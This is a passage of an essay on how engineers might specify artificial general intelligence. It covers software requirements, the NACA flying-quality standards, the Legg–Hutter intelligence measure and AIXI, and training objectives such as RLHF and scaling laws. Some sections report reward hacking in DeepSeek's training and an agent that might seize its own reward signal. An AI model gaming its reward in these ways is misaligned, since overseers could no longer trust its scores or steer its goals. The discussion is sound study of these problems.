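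John McCarthy, who had studied problems that come with a test, disagreed with Parnas about missile defence. In a draft reply, *Computing for SDI* (JMC, 1985), he wrote that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. A later draft (JMC, 1985) adds that programming errors had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than faulty hardware had, though McCarthy noted that nobody seemed to have done the survey needed to check this. His first point is fair, but it doesn't answer Parnas's main objection, because even a perfect method of verification needs a specification to verify the program against.

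Parnas's conclusion depends on missing requirements, no realistic test and no chance to make repairs. Much of the software that people use every day also has missing requirements, but it can be tested realistically and repaired. For example, a company can release a faulty chatbot and correct it. His argument fully applies to AGI only if some AGI failures would be as sudden and as hard to repair as a failed missile defence. Even then, it mostly concerns whether anyone could trust the machine.

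### Writing the specification as if it had come first

Parnas did not expect ordinary projects to begin with a finished specification. In 1986, *A Rational Design Process*, which he wrote with his colleague Paul Clements, gave seven reasons why no software project ever runs smoothly from requirements to code. The reasons were that customers rarely know exactly what they want, many important facts emerge only during the work, people cannot take in all the details even when they have them, outside events change the job, programmers make mistakes, they have favourite ideas, and companies reuse old software to save money.

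Their advice was to "fake" the ideal process. The team tries to write its documents in the proper order, beginning with the requirements. If it lacks some information, it notes the gap where the information belongs and designs the program assuming that this part will change. When someone finds an error, the team corrects the document and everything that depends on it. The final documents read as if the designers had known what they wanted from the beginning, but also record which alternatives the team rejected and why.

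Parnas and Clements compared this to mathematics. A mathematician's first proof often comes out of a long struggle, but the published one is much simpler because readers want to know why the theorem is true, not how someone found it. As a practical example, they cited the requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a Navy aircraft, which testers were still using to choose their tests years after it was written.

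The claim that engineers cannot build what they have not specified therefore looks too strong. A team may finish the specification late, but it needs one before it can run an acceptance test, because without a requirements document, as Parnas and Clements put it, "we do not know what to test for".

People who write a specification late are tempted to describe whatever the program does and call that the requirement. Parnas and Clements had two rules to prevent this. Every statement must be true of all acceptable products, so it cannot depend on how the program being built works, and the users' representatives must approve the document. A company that defined AGI around the strengths of its own models would break the first rule.

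Programmers are now having a similar argument about AI tools that write code from a description. In *On co-specs and tri-checks*, Garner (2026) agrees both with those who consider describing what you want the most important skill and with those who reply that people learn what they are building only by building it.

### How pilots' opinions became requirements

Aircraft engineers once wanted aeroplanes that handled well, a goal about as vague as "intelligent". Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer, studied how American engineers turned this goal into requirements between 1918 and 1943, and included the case in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*.

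People were flying long before they had the requirements or much useful theory. *Early Developments in Stability and Control*, a chapter on the period up to 1918, describes how practical designers improved aircraft empirically and how theory only started to affect their work at the end of the First World War. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane was unstable, meaning it did not return to steady flight by itself after a gust. Even so, Harper and Cooper (1984), in *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, attribute the brothers' success largely to handling that was adequate for the task. This is a good precedent for engineering before theory, but the Wrights had a clear test of success, because anyone could see whether the machine stayed in the air under a pilot's control.

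Vincenti's article *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?*, in Invention & Technology, tells the early part of the story. Wind-tunnel experiments in the 1910s could measure how stable a design was, but not how stable it ought to be. The common advice was that aeroplanes should be stable, "but not too stable". Pilots were little help at first. In 1921 an engineer and a test pilot at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American aviation research agency, reported that pilots generally couldn't tell a stable machine from an unstable one if the controls were light. Thousands of pilots had trained on the Curtiss "Jenny", which was unstable.

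By 1935 nearly everyone in the field thought some stability was obviously necessary. Vincenti attributes the change to new demands on pilots, who were making longer and more tiring flights, landing at higher speeds, flying on instruments alone and taking their hands off the controls to use the radio.

That agreement still gave designers no numbers. NACA's engineers therefore developed instruments and a standard set of test flights, a stage that Soule (1940) covers in *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes*. By 1941 they had fully tested 16 aeroplanes of various types, and they compared the measurements with pilots' opinions of the aircraft. Gilruth (1943) turned the results into a list of requirements in *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes*.

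One of them covers how hard a pilot must pull on the controls in a steady turn. A turn presses the pilot into the seat, and engineers measure the effect in *g*, with level flight at 1 *g*. Gilruth set three limits:

- in fighters and other light types, less than 6 pounds of pull for each additional *g*;
- in transports and heavy bombers, less than 50 pounds for each additional *g*;
- in every aeroplane, a pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the greatest load that the structure may safely carry.

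The 30-pound minimum keeps a pilot from overloading the aeroplane by accident. For a fighter with a limit of 9 *g*, which is 8 *g* more than level flight, the minimum is 30 ÷ 8 = 3.75 pounds per *g*, which Gilruth rounded to about 4. Fighter pilots considered anything above 6 pounds per *g* heavy. A fighter that needs 5 pounds per *g* passes, since its pilot must pull 40 pounds to reach the limit. One that needs 3 fails because 24 pounds would be enough, and one that needs 7 is too heavy. Anyone with the right instruments can check this without asking a pilot's opinion.

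The comparison also showed that pilots judged sideways control by the angle of the spiral that a wing tip traces as the aeroplane rolls. Engineers calculate this angle as *pb*/2*V*, where *p* is the rate of roll in radians per second, *b* the wingspan and *V* the airspeed. Across about 20 aeroplanes, pilots were always dissatisfied when the value was below 0.07. Some properties that theorists had studied turned out not to matter. For example, Gilruth set no requirement for damping a slow oscillation in speed, because it had no connection with how well pilots could fly the aeroplane.

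He expected later work to revise the list. According to Invention & Technology, designers have since reversed their position on stability and build fighters that are deliberately unstable, with automatic controls that make them feel stable to the pilot.

### How far the precedent helps AGI

Gilruth's requirements show that engineers can start with a vague wish and end with a specification. To do this, they needed judges whose opinions were fairly consistent, a known use for the machine, and a way to learn from each test.

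The pilots' strength set firm limits on the controls, and their opinions matched the measurements closely enough to produce a figure like 0.07. AGI has many human judges, but they do not reliably judge the ability in question. For instance, the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's first trial judged mostly by style and manner.

AGI most clearly lacks a known use. At any one time between the wars, fighters and bombers had different and fairly definite jobs, even though the use of aircraft changed over the period, so Gilruth could allow 6 pounds for a fighter and 50 for a bomber. A general machine is supposed to take on jobs that nobody has listed. Developers can pick one job, such as helping programmers, and follow NACA's method, but this will produce a specification for a programming assistant rather than a general machine.

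AGI developers get feedback faster than aircraft engineers did, since they can alter a model and try it on thousands of tasks without building and flying anything. But their results are harder to interpret. When a fighter pilot complained of heavy controls, the engineers wanted to fix exactly that. A wrong answer from a language model shows a fault in one task, but it doesn't show how much that task should count towards generality.

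Gilruth also had satisfactory and unsatisfactory aeroplanes to compare, so he could look for the measurement that separated them. Nobody has built a machine that everyone accepts as generally intelligent. Researchers can use people as the satisfactory example instead, but people differ from machines in many ways that have nothing to do with intelligence. A measurement that separates people from machines may reflect one of those differences, as the imitation game does.

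## From the term AGI to a formula for intelligence, 1997 to 2015

Researchers used the term "artificial general intelligence" before they agreed on what it meant. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technologies might set off arms races. He meant machines that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations.

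The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did most to spread the term, learned of Gubrud's paper only later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. They thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, implied that existing programs were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

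Goertzel admits that the term AGI has weak points. He writes that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means except in highly abstract mathematics. Legg later worked on that mathematics.

### Three working definitions

Several researchers had their own definitions, and each implies a different engineering project. In 1995 the computer scientist Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has to act without ever having enough facts or time to guarantee the right answer. Engineers who accepted Wang's definition would build a program with limited memory and processing power that takes on questions nobody prepared it for, gives the best answer it can find in the time available, and revises that answer when new evidence arrives. Wang has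 spent decades on such a program, a reasoning system called NARS. *Pathways to AGI* points out that a calculator or a search engine may outperform people in a bounded area without showing general intelligence in this sense.

Goertzel's 2006 definition is "achieving complex goals in complex environments". It puts no limit on resources, so engineers could combine whatever components help and judge the result by how difficult its goals are. To use the definition as a test, they would first have to decide how to measure a goal's complexity and how much is enough.

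In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed an "employment test" that would measure progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He argued that engineers should build "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each job.

Nilsson's proposal comes closest to an acceptance test because employers already have some idea of what work is acceptable. But the share of jobs that machines can do is not enough to distinguish one educable machine from a thousand specialised ones. A tester would also have to require that the same machine learn every job, and limit how much teaching it may receive.

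The three definitions can also disagree about the same machine. A machine that did every human job by looking up the right action in a table prepared in advance would score perfectly on Nilsson's measure, the share of jobs a machine can do, and would probably meet Goertzel's definition. It would fail Wang's because it never adapts.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that left no room for such disagreements. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

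An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Rewards convey the goal because an arbitrary machine may not understand language, and animal trainers use food in much the same way.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and wins a reward if it is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds, and a good agent will notice this and switch to guessing two.

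To score an agent, Legg and Hutter had to decide how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time scale by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An endless coin game meets this condition if the prize is ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, and so on. An agent that always guesses one head can expect a total of ½.

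The whole measure is a single sum:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- *μ* (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
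- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the results for every environment that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on how much pattern something has, not on its size. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. In the formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 3-bit environment has a weight of one eighth and a 4-bit environment one sixteenth.

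This is the weighted average that Majumdar uses for generality, with an infinite list of tasks and weights that depend only on each task's simplicity. Legg and Hutter specify which tasks count and how much each one counts, two of the things missing from "as capable as a person". They could not weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many.

### Why simple environments count for more

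The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that ordinary intelligence tests rely on it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, which is the right answer only if simple rules are preferred. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58.

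Legg and Hutter want to reward this preference even though it sometimes leads to failure. They describe a game in which a questioner asks "Yes or no?" about each of twenty banknotes. Each "yes" wins the note and each "no" loses it, so by the thirteenth note a sensible player says "yes". The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth note. A dim player who has missed the pattern might survive by luck, but Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the more intelligent answer.

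*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One reason to doubt that appeal is that the tasks people care about are rarely simple in the formula's sense. A task that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1000), so learning to do it perfectly barely changes an agent's score. Preferring simple explanations is reasonable for an agent that has to guess which environment it is in, but that doesn't mean an examiner who already knows which tasks matter should weight them by simplicity.

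### A worked example

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter fix a "reference machine", which acts as the programming language for measuring complexity. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents. Agent A gets the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the other two, while agent B does the reverse.

| | Reward of A | Reward of B | Complexity and weight on machine 1 | Complexity and weight on machine 2 |
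|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 8 bits, 0.004 |
| Environment 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 bits, 0.031 | 3 bits, 0.125 |
| Environment 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 bits, 0.004 | 5 bits, 0.031 |
| Score of A | | | 0.125 | 0.004 |
| Score of B | | | 0.035 | 0.156 |

On machine 1, agent A is more than three times as intelligent as agent B, though A fails in two of the three environments. On machine 2, with both agents unchanged, B is 40 times as intelligent as A.

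A well-known theorem limits how much an object's complexity can differ between machines. Any general-purpose machine can run programs written for another if it first loads a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. This hardly matters for very complex objects, but even a few bits can change a weight a great deal. In the example, environment 1's complexity rises by 5 bits, which divides its weight by 32.

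Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple, but had found no elegant way to single out the right machine. They still listed "objective" among the properties of their measure because, they argued, it depends on no subjective criteria. This claim is hard to accept when somebody has to choose the machine.

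### How the formula ranks agents

Legg and Hutter could not calculate the scores of real agents, but they could reason about how some simple agents would rank. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom because it fails to exploit even obvious patterns. A basic learner that records which action tends to earn a good reward after each observation does better in almost every environment. If it also remembers its own previous actions, it can learn to alternate between two buttons when only alternation is rewarded.

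Planning ahead also helps an agent earn more reward. In one of their environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over the first two rounds, resting yields about 0.05 in total, while climbing and then sliding yields 0.25. An agent that maximizes only its next reward will stay at the bottom except when it climbs by accident.

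The chess computer Deep Blue ranks below even the basic learner. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue fails at everything else. This ranking seems right for a measure of generality, and it addresses the old worry that people will mistake each impressive narrow program for a step towards a general one.

Legg and Hutter could not say where humans fall on the scale. Human brains are specialised to process what the human senses deliver, so people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, and only experiments could show whether they do. The formula also sets no minimum score for AGI, so an engineer who knew a machine's exact score would still have to choose a threshold, and could not use the human score because nobody knows it.

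An agent's internal workings do not affect its score. The philosopher Ned Block had objected that a machine could pass the Turing test with a vast table of prepared answers. Legg and Hutter reply that if such a table succeeded in a huge range of environments, they would not care that it was a table. They also reject resource limits like those in Wang's definition. They argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. François Chollet, whose tests came later, disagrees and defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

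The choice depends on what engineers want the definition for. A buyer who only wants tasks done can ignore the machine's method. But nobody can test a machine in every environment, and its method is evidence of how it would perform in the untested ones. A tester who learns that a program is a table of prepared answers has good reason to expect it to fail outside the table.

A high score would not show that a machine is safe either, because the formula counts reward no matter what the reward is for. Legg and Hutter also note that a perfect agent able to control its own reward might simply give itself the maximum, which they compare to a person taking drugs. They suggest a separate "goal system" that would interpret the state of the world and reward the agent accordingly, but somebody would still have to specify what that system should reward.

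### AIXI, the ideal agent

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined before he and Legg worked out the measure. AIXI starts with a degree of belief in every environment that a program can describe, with more belief in simpler ones. After each observation it lowers its belief in environments that made the observation unlikely. It then considers every possible course of future events and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

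A simplified version with only two candidate environments shows how this works. In the coin game, suppose a program for fair coins takes 5 bits and one for coins with heads on both sides takes 8. The starting weights are 1/32 and 1/256, which makes fair coins eight times as likely. Guessing one head then has a 44% chance of being right and guessing two heads a 33% chance, so the agent guesses one. Two heads then come up three times in a row. This has a 1 in 64 chance of happening with fair coins but is certain with two-headed coins, so the odds shift from 8 to 1 in favour of fair coins to 8 to 1 against. Guessing two heads now has a 92% chance of being right, and the agent switches.

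Hutter proved that AIXI eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can do so. This makes AIXI a formal description of what an ideal general agent would do, but nobody can run it.

The reference machine, however, determines AIXI's starting beliefs as well as the weights in the formula. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of machine can keep AIXI from ever correcting those beliefs. On some machines, for example, by far the shortest program describes a world in which any action other than resting leads to zero reward forever. AIXI starts out almost certain that it lives in that world, so it rests and never collects the evidence that would change its mind. Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable machine can make AIXI imitate any computable policy, provided that the policy keeps bringing in some reward. They also proved that AIXI set up on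 a bad machine can score close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights, and that any computable agent scores close to the maximum under some choice of machine. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

These proofs use machines designed to cause problems, and a short, natural programming language may cause none. But Leike and Hutter removed the mathematical support for the earlier hope that the choice of machine would hardly matter. Anyone who picks a reference machine is also choosing the weights of the tasks, although this is much harder to see than in a list of tasks with percentages.

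### From the definition to a test

No program can compute the measure exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run for ever, and no general procedure can identify all of them. A long search can keep finding shorter programs, but the searcher won't always know when it has found the shortest. For this reason, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". The sum also covers infinitely many environments, so a tester can try only a sample.

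Test designers can replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time, such as the mathematician Leonid Levin's, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A search can then drop any program that has run too long to be the simplest, so the search always ends. José Hernández-Orallo used Levin's measure in the 1990s for the C-Test, a set of letter puzzles with a calculated difficulty. "a, d, g, j, _" has complexity 9 and the answer m. "a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _" has complexity 12 and the answer g, because it interleaves a forward series with a backward one. The test gave sensible results when people took it. According to Legg and Hutter, it was the only usable test so far to have come from a formal definition of intelligence, but they criticised it because the test-taker only continues patterns and never acts on anything.

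In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a test in which the subject acts in a series of environments. They balanced the environments so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average, and made the tasks harder or easier depending on how well the subject was doing. An examiner could stop the test at any time and have an estimate of the subject's intelligence, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran.

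Legg and Veness used a more direct method. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, treated each one as an environment, and averaged an agent's rewards over a large sample. Short programs came up more often, so they counted for more in the average without being weighted separately. Legg and Veness compared an agent that acts at random, several standard learning algorithms and a program that roughly approximates AIXI. The agents' scores fell in about the order specialists would expect.

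That is a useful but limited check on the formula. If the results had contradicted the experts, people would have doubted the test, so at this stage the test still depended on the experts' judgement. All the agents were also far simpler than anything people might call AGI.

### Can an ideal guide without being computed?

Legg and Hutter answered critics who said a definition should be practical by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define an infinite sequence as random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so people run a number of statistical tests, and a sequence that passes may still have a pattern. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing those tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argued that it is better to keep the strict definition and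 look for better tests.

This is a good defence against the charge that the measure cannot be computed. It also describes what happens when people treat a benchmark as the definition of a capability and developers then optimise for the benchmark. Simon's chess programs also rely on approximations. The ideal has even helped people build a program, the approximation of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker from rewards alone.

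The comparison with randomness does not hold for the choice of reference machine, however. An infinite sequence that is random according to one machine is random according to all of them, because the constant difference between machines stops mattering as the sequence gets longer. Mathematicians who test for randomness are therefore approximating the same ideal, whichever machine they use. The choice of machine still matters for agents, as the example with A and B shows, so two people who test for universal intelligence with different machines may be approximating different ideals.

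The measure is a formal definition only after someone has chosen the machine, and even then it is not a specification that an engineer can check a system against. It does disprove the claim that nobody has ever defined general intelligence precisely. But it also gives critics a better argument, because defining intelligence precisely did not settle which abilities should count.

### General agents and world models

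Later theorists asked what a general agent must contain, which is closer to what a builder needs to know. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This "world model" describes how likely each outcome is after each action.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 70% of the time, and an examiner wants to find out whether a robot knows this. The examiner asks the robot to push the door ten times, but first to press one of two buttons. The left button commits it to the goal of opening the door at most six times, and the right button to opening it more than six times. A competent robot presses the right button because more than six openings are likelier. If the examiner raises the dividing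 line to seven, the robot switches to the left button. The switching point shows that the robot treats the probability as about 0.7. More pushes would give a more precise estimate, but only if the robot can handle longer goals.

The theorem applies to agents that reliably achieve long goals in an environment they can fully observe, with a finite number of states and fixed rules. Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. Real environments rarely meet these conditions, so builders can use the theorem as a guide to what to expect, but it does not cover every useful machine.

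Even so, it identifies a part that certain general agents must have, which was missing when Simon compared AI to architecture. It also counts against the claim that engineers must specify what they build. If training produces an agent that reaches enough long goals, the agent will contain a world model even if nobody specified one. Safety engineers may be able to extract that model and check what the agent expects its actions to do.

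### The relativity of AGI, checked

Majumdar takes the most systematic approach to the missing definition in his preprint of January 2026. Once a speaker has stated the tasks, their weights, the measure and the budget, an agent counts as an AGI if it satisfies nine conditions, or axioms:

- breadth, which is an adequate score on nearly all tasks by weight;
- adaptivity, which is reaching an adequate score on a new task after limited practice;
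- transfer, which is doing better on new tasks because of experience with earlier ones;
- compositionality, which is being able to do two tasks in combination if it can do each separately;
- robustness, which is losing little performance when a task changes slightly;
- autonomy, which is turning general goals into successful action;
- tool use, which is scoring higher with tools than without them;
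- calibration, which is being confident about as often as it is right;
- adherence to constraints, such as safety rules.

The list is a reasonable summary of what people want from AGI, and a project could turn it into a specification by filling in the numbers. But some axioms have odd results. The tool-use axiom requires an agent's average score to rise by a fixed margin when it gets tools. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.1, an agent that averages 0.95 without tools can't improve enough to count as an AGI.

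Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one task distribution and not under another. This follows from moving all the weight from a task the agent does well to one it does badly. Leike and Hutter found the same difficulty in the choice of reference machine.

The proof of Majumdar's "fragility" theorem doesn't establish that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can make any agent with some weakness lose its status, because it requires the shift to be larger than the tolerated failure rate. Only an agent already at the limit can lose its status through a tiny change, and every other agent is guaranteed to keep it under small enough shifts. Suppose the breadth axiom tolerates failure on 5% of tasks by weight, and an agent fails on 1%. Moving 0.1% of the weight onto a task that it fails raises its failure rate to about 1.1%, so it still passes. It takes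 a shift of about 4% to make the agent fail, and it will keep meeting the axiom under any smaller shift.

A similar error affects the theorem that universal robustness is impossible. Majumdar argues that an agent fails the robustness axiom if a small change to the tasks makes it do markedly worse on any positive share of them. But the axiom allows this on a certain share of tasks, so the conclusion follows only if that share is zero.

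Majumdar's boldest claim, derived from Rice's theorem, is that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. The same theorem rules out a universal checker for sorting programs. But it covers programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents have fixed limits on time and computing power, which can determine whether certification is possible. If there are 1,000 tasks with a limit of one hour each, an examiner can run the agent on all of them in 1,000 hours and calculate whether it meets the breadth axiom. If there are infinitely many tasks, a procedure may not always be able to give a certain answer.

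Engineers seldom need that certainty. If they can draw tasks at random from the stated distribution, they can estimate an agent's failure rate from a sample. An agent with a true failure rate of 5% would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing ten or fewer of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks. No finite sample can determine whether an agent exactly on the pass mark meets it, but most industrial quality tests have the same limitation.

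Majumdar also concludes that a machine cannot improve itself by repeatedly certifying that its successor is an AGI. This would be a problem only for a plan that needs a certifier to be right about every possible program. A machine, like a human engineer, could instead test one successor on a large sample of tasks and accept a small risk of error. The sample would have to come from the tasks the successor will face, and no one knows how to draw such a sample for a machine meant to do work nobody has listed.

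## Training general systems without defining generality, 2018 to 2026

The companies that built today's most general AI systems chose precisely defined quantities that a computer can calculate and trained models to improve them. None of these quantities refers to general intelligence, and the companies did not start from Legg and Hutter's formula or any other definition of it.

### Predicting the next word

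In 2018 researchers at OpenAI had huge amounts of raw text but few labelled examples for any particular language task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained a model in two stages, first on raw text and then on labelled examples of each task. daviddmc, in *GPT*, a set of notes on the paper, gives the objective of the first stage:

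*L* = Σ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ₋ₖ, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁; *Θ*)

- *u*ᵢ is one token of the training text, which is a word or a piece of a word.
- *u*ᵢ₋ₖ to *u*ᵢ₋₁ are the *k* tokens before it.
- *Θ* (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- *P* is the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next.
- Σ adds up the results for the whole text.

Training raises this sum. Researchers usually report the average per token with the sign reversed and call it the loss, so lower is better. If a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5 after "the cat sat on the", its loss on that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11.

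The objective shows exactly which of two models predicts a text better, but not whether the text is true or useful. A model therefore gains as much from predicting a falsehood on a web page as from predicting a fact. But good prediction takes more than grammar. A model that expects "Lima" after "The capital of Peru is" must have learned some geography, and a model will predict the last line of a worked sum better if it can add.

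### Human preferences and checkable answers

A model trained only to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often list several in a row. Developers wanted answers but had no formula for a good one, so they turned to people's judgements, as OpenAI's researchers did in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

In the usual version of the method, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit the choices. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

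1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

where *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the scores of A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is about 73%. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The score is two steps away from what they want, since the raters' choices stand in for the quality of the answer and the reward model stands in for the raters.

Some answers need no rater. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see whether it works. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards of this kind alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the formula:

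reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The two parts have equal weight. The first rewards the model for a correct answer, and the second for putting its reasoning between the required markers.

During training, the model's responses grew longer and it began to re-examine its approach to a problem, although neither reward measured length or re-examination. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the responses were also hard to read and mixed languages, which neither reward discouraged. For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language and a final round of training on human preferences. This is close to the cycle Partridge and Wilks called RUDE, except that the developers edited the objective instead of the program.

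DeepSeek avoided reward models for maths and coding because it had found them prone to "reward hacking", in which training raises the score without improving the answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the company used reward models only in the last stage, for helpfulness and safety, once the reasoning skills were in place. Simple rules cannot check whether an answer is helpful, so DeepSeek had to rely on reward models for the qualities that were hardest to specify, despite the risk of reward hacking.

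### Scaling laws

By 2020 OpenAI's researchers could forecast how well a larger model would predict text before they trained it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When neither data nor computing power held a model back, its loss followed a simple formula:

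*L*(*N*) = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076

Here *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and word positions, and *N*₀ is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³, that the researchers fitted to their results.

Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.30, which means it gives the correct token a typical probability of 10%. A model twice as large would have a loss of about 2.18 and a typical probability of about 11%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The researchers found similar formulas for data and computing power, but the shape of the network mattered little. With the number of parameters fixed, varying the ratio of width to depth fortyfold changed the loss only slightly.

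These formulas are fits to measurements, and no theory guarantees that they will continue to hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local models because the slope can change from one set of conditions to another. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so the trend had to break down by that size. The loss cannot fall to zero because the next word in human writing is not completely predictable.

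Scaling laws are a better basis for a forecast than the early successes that Dreyfus warned about, since some of the trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. But they forecast the loss, which is only a proxy for ability. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve results on useful language tasks, and they warned that smooth changes in loss could hide large changes in ability. They compared this to an economy, where the inventions behind steady growth can't be identified from the growth itself.

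### GPT-3's unspecified abilities

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as any model in the scaling experiments. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it without training it further on any of the test tasks. They typed an instruction, often with some examples, and let the model continue the text. For a translation, they could write several English phrases, each followed by its French version, and then one more English phrase.

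GPT-3 could translate, unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word in a sentence after seeing one definition. On a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples, the best result at the time for a system that could not look anything up. It also attempted the kind of task that the pronoun program in the 1980s example was meant for, though nobody had written it a rule for pronouns. In sentences such as "The advisor met with the advisee because she wanted to get advice", it picked the right person 64% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

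The model did badly on other tasks that look no harder, such as deciding whether two sentences used a word in the same way, even when it was given examples. The training objective did not indicate which tasks the model would do well on. Brown and colleagues had predicted, more generally, that larger models would be better at picking up a task from examples, and this came true. Across 42 benchmarks, scores with examples rose faster with model size than scores without them.

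This complicates the distinction between building an ability and finding it. The researchers wrote that they wanted language systems to have the "fluidity and generality" of people who move easily between tasks. They deliberately achieved some of this breadth, but had to test GPT-3 to discover its individual abilities. They also could not tell how far it learned a task from the examples in its prompt and how far it recognised the task from its training text. It must have learned translation during training, but puzzles with nonsense words were probably new to it.

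Brown and colleagues did not expect prediction alone to keep working. They noted that their training objective gives every token the same weight, however unimportant, and that a useful assistant may need to pursue goals as well as predict text. They suggested learning the objective from people and adding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and developers later did both.

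### The argument from the success of language models

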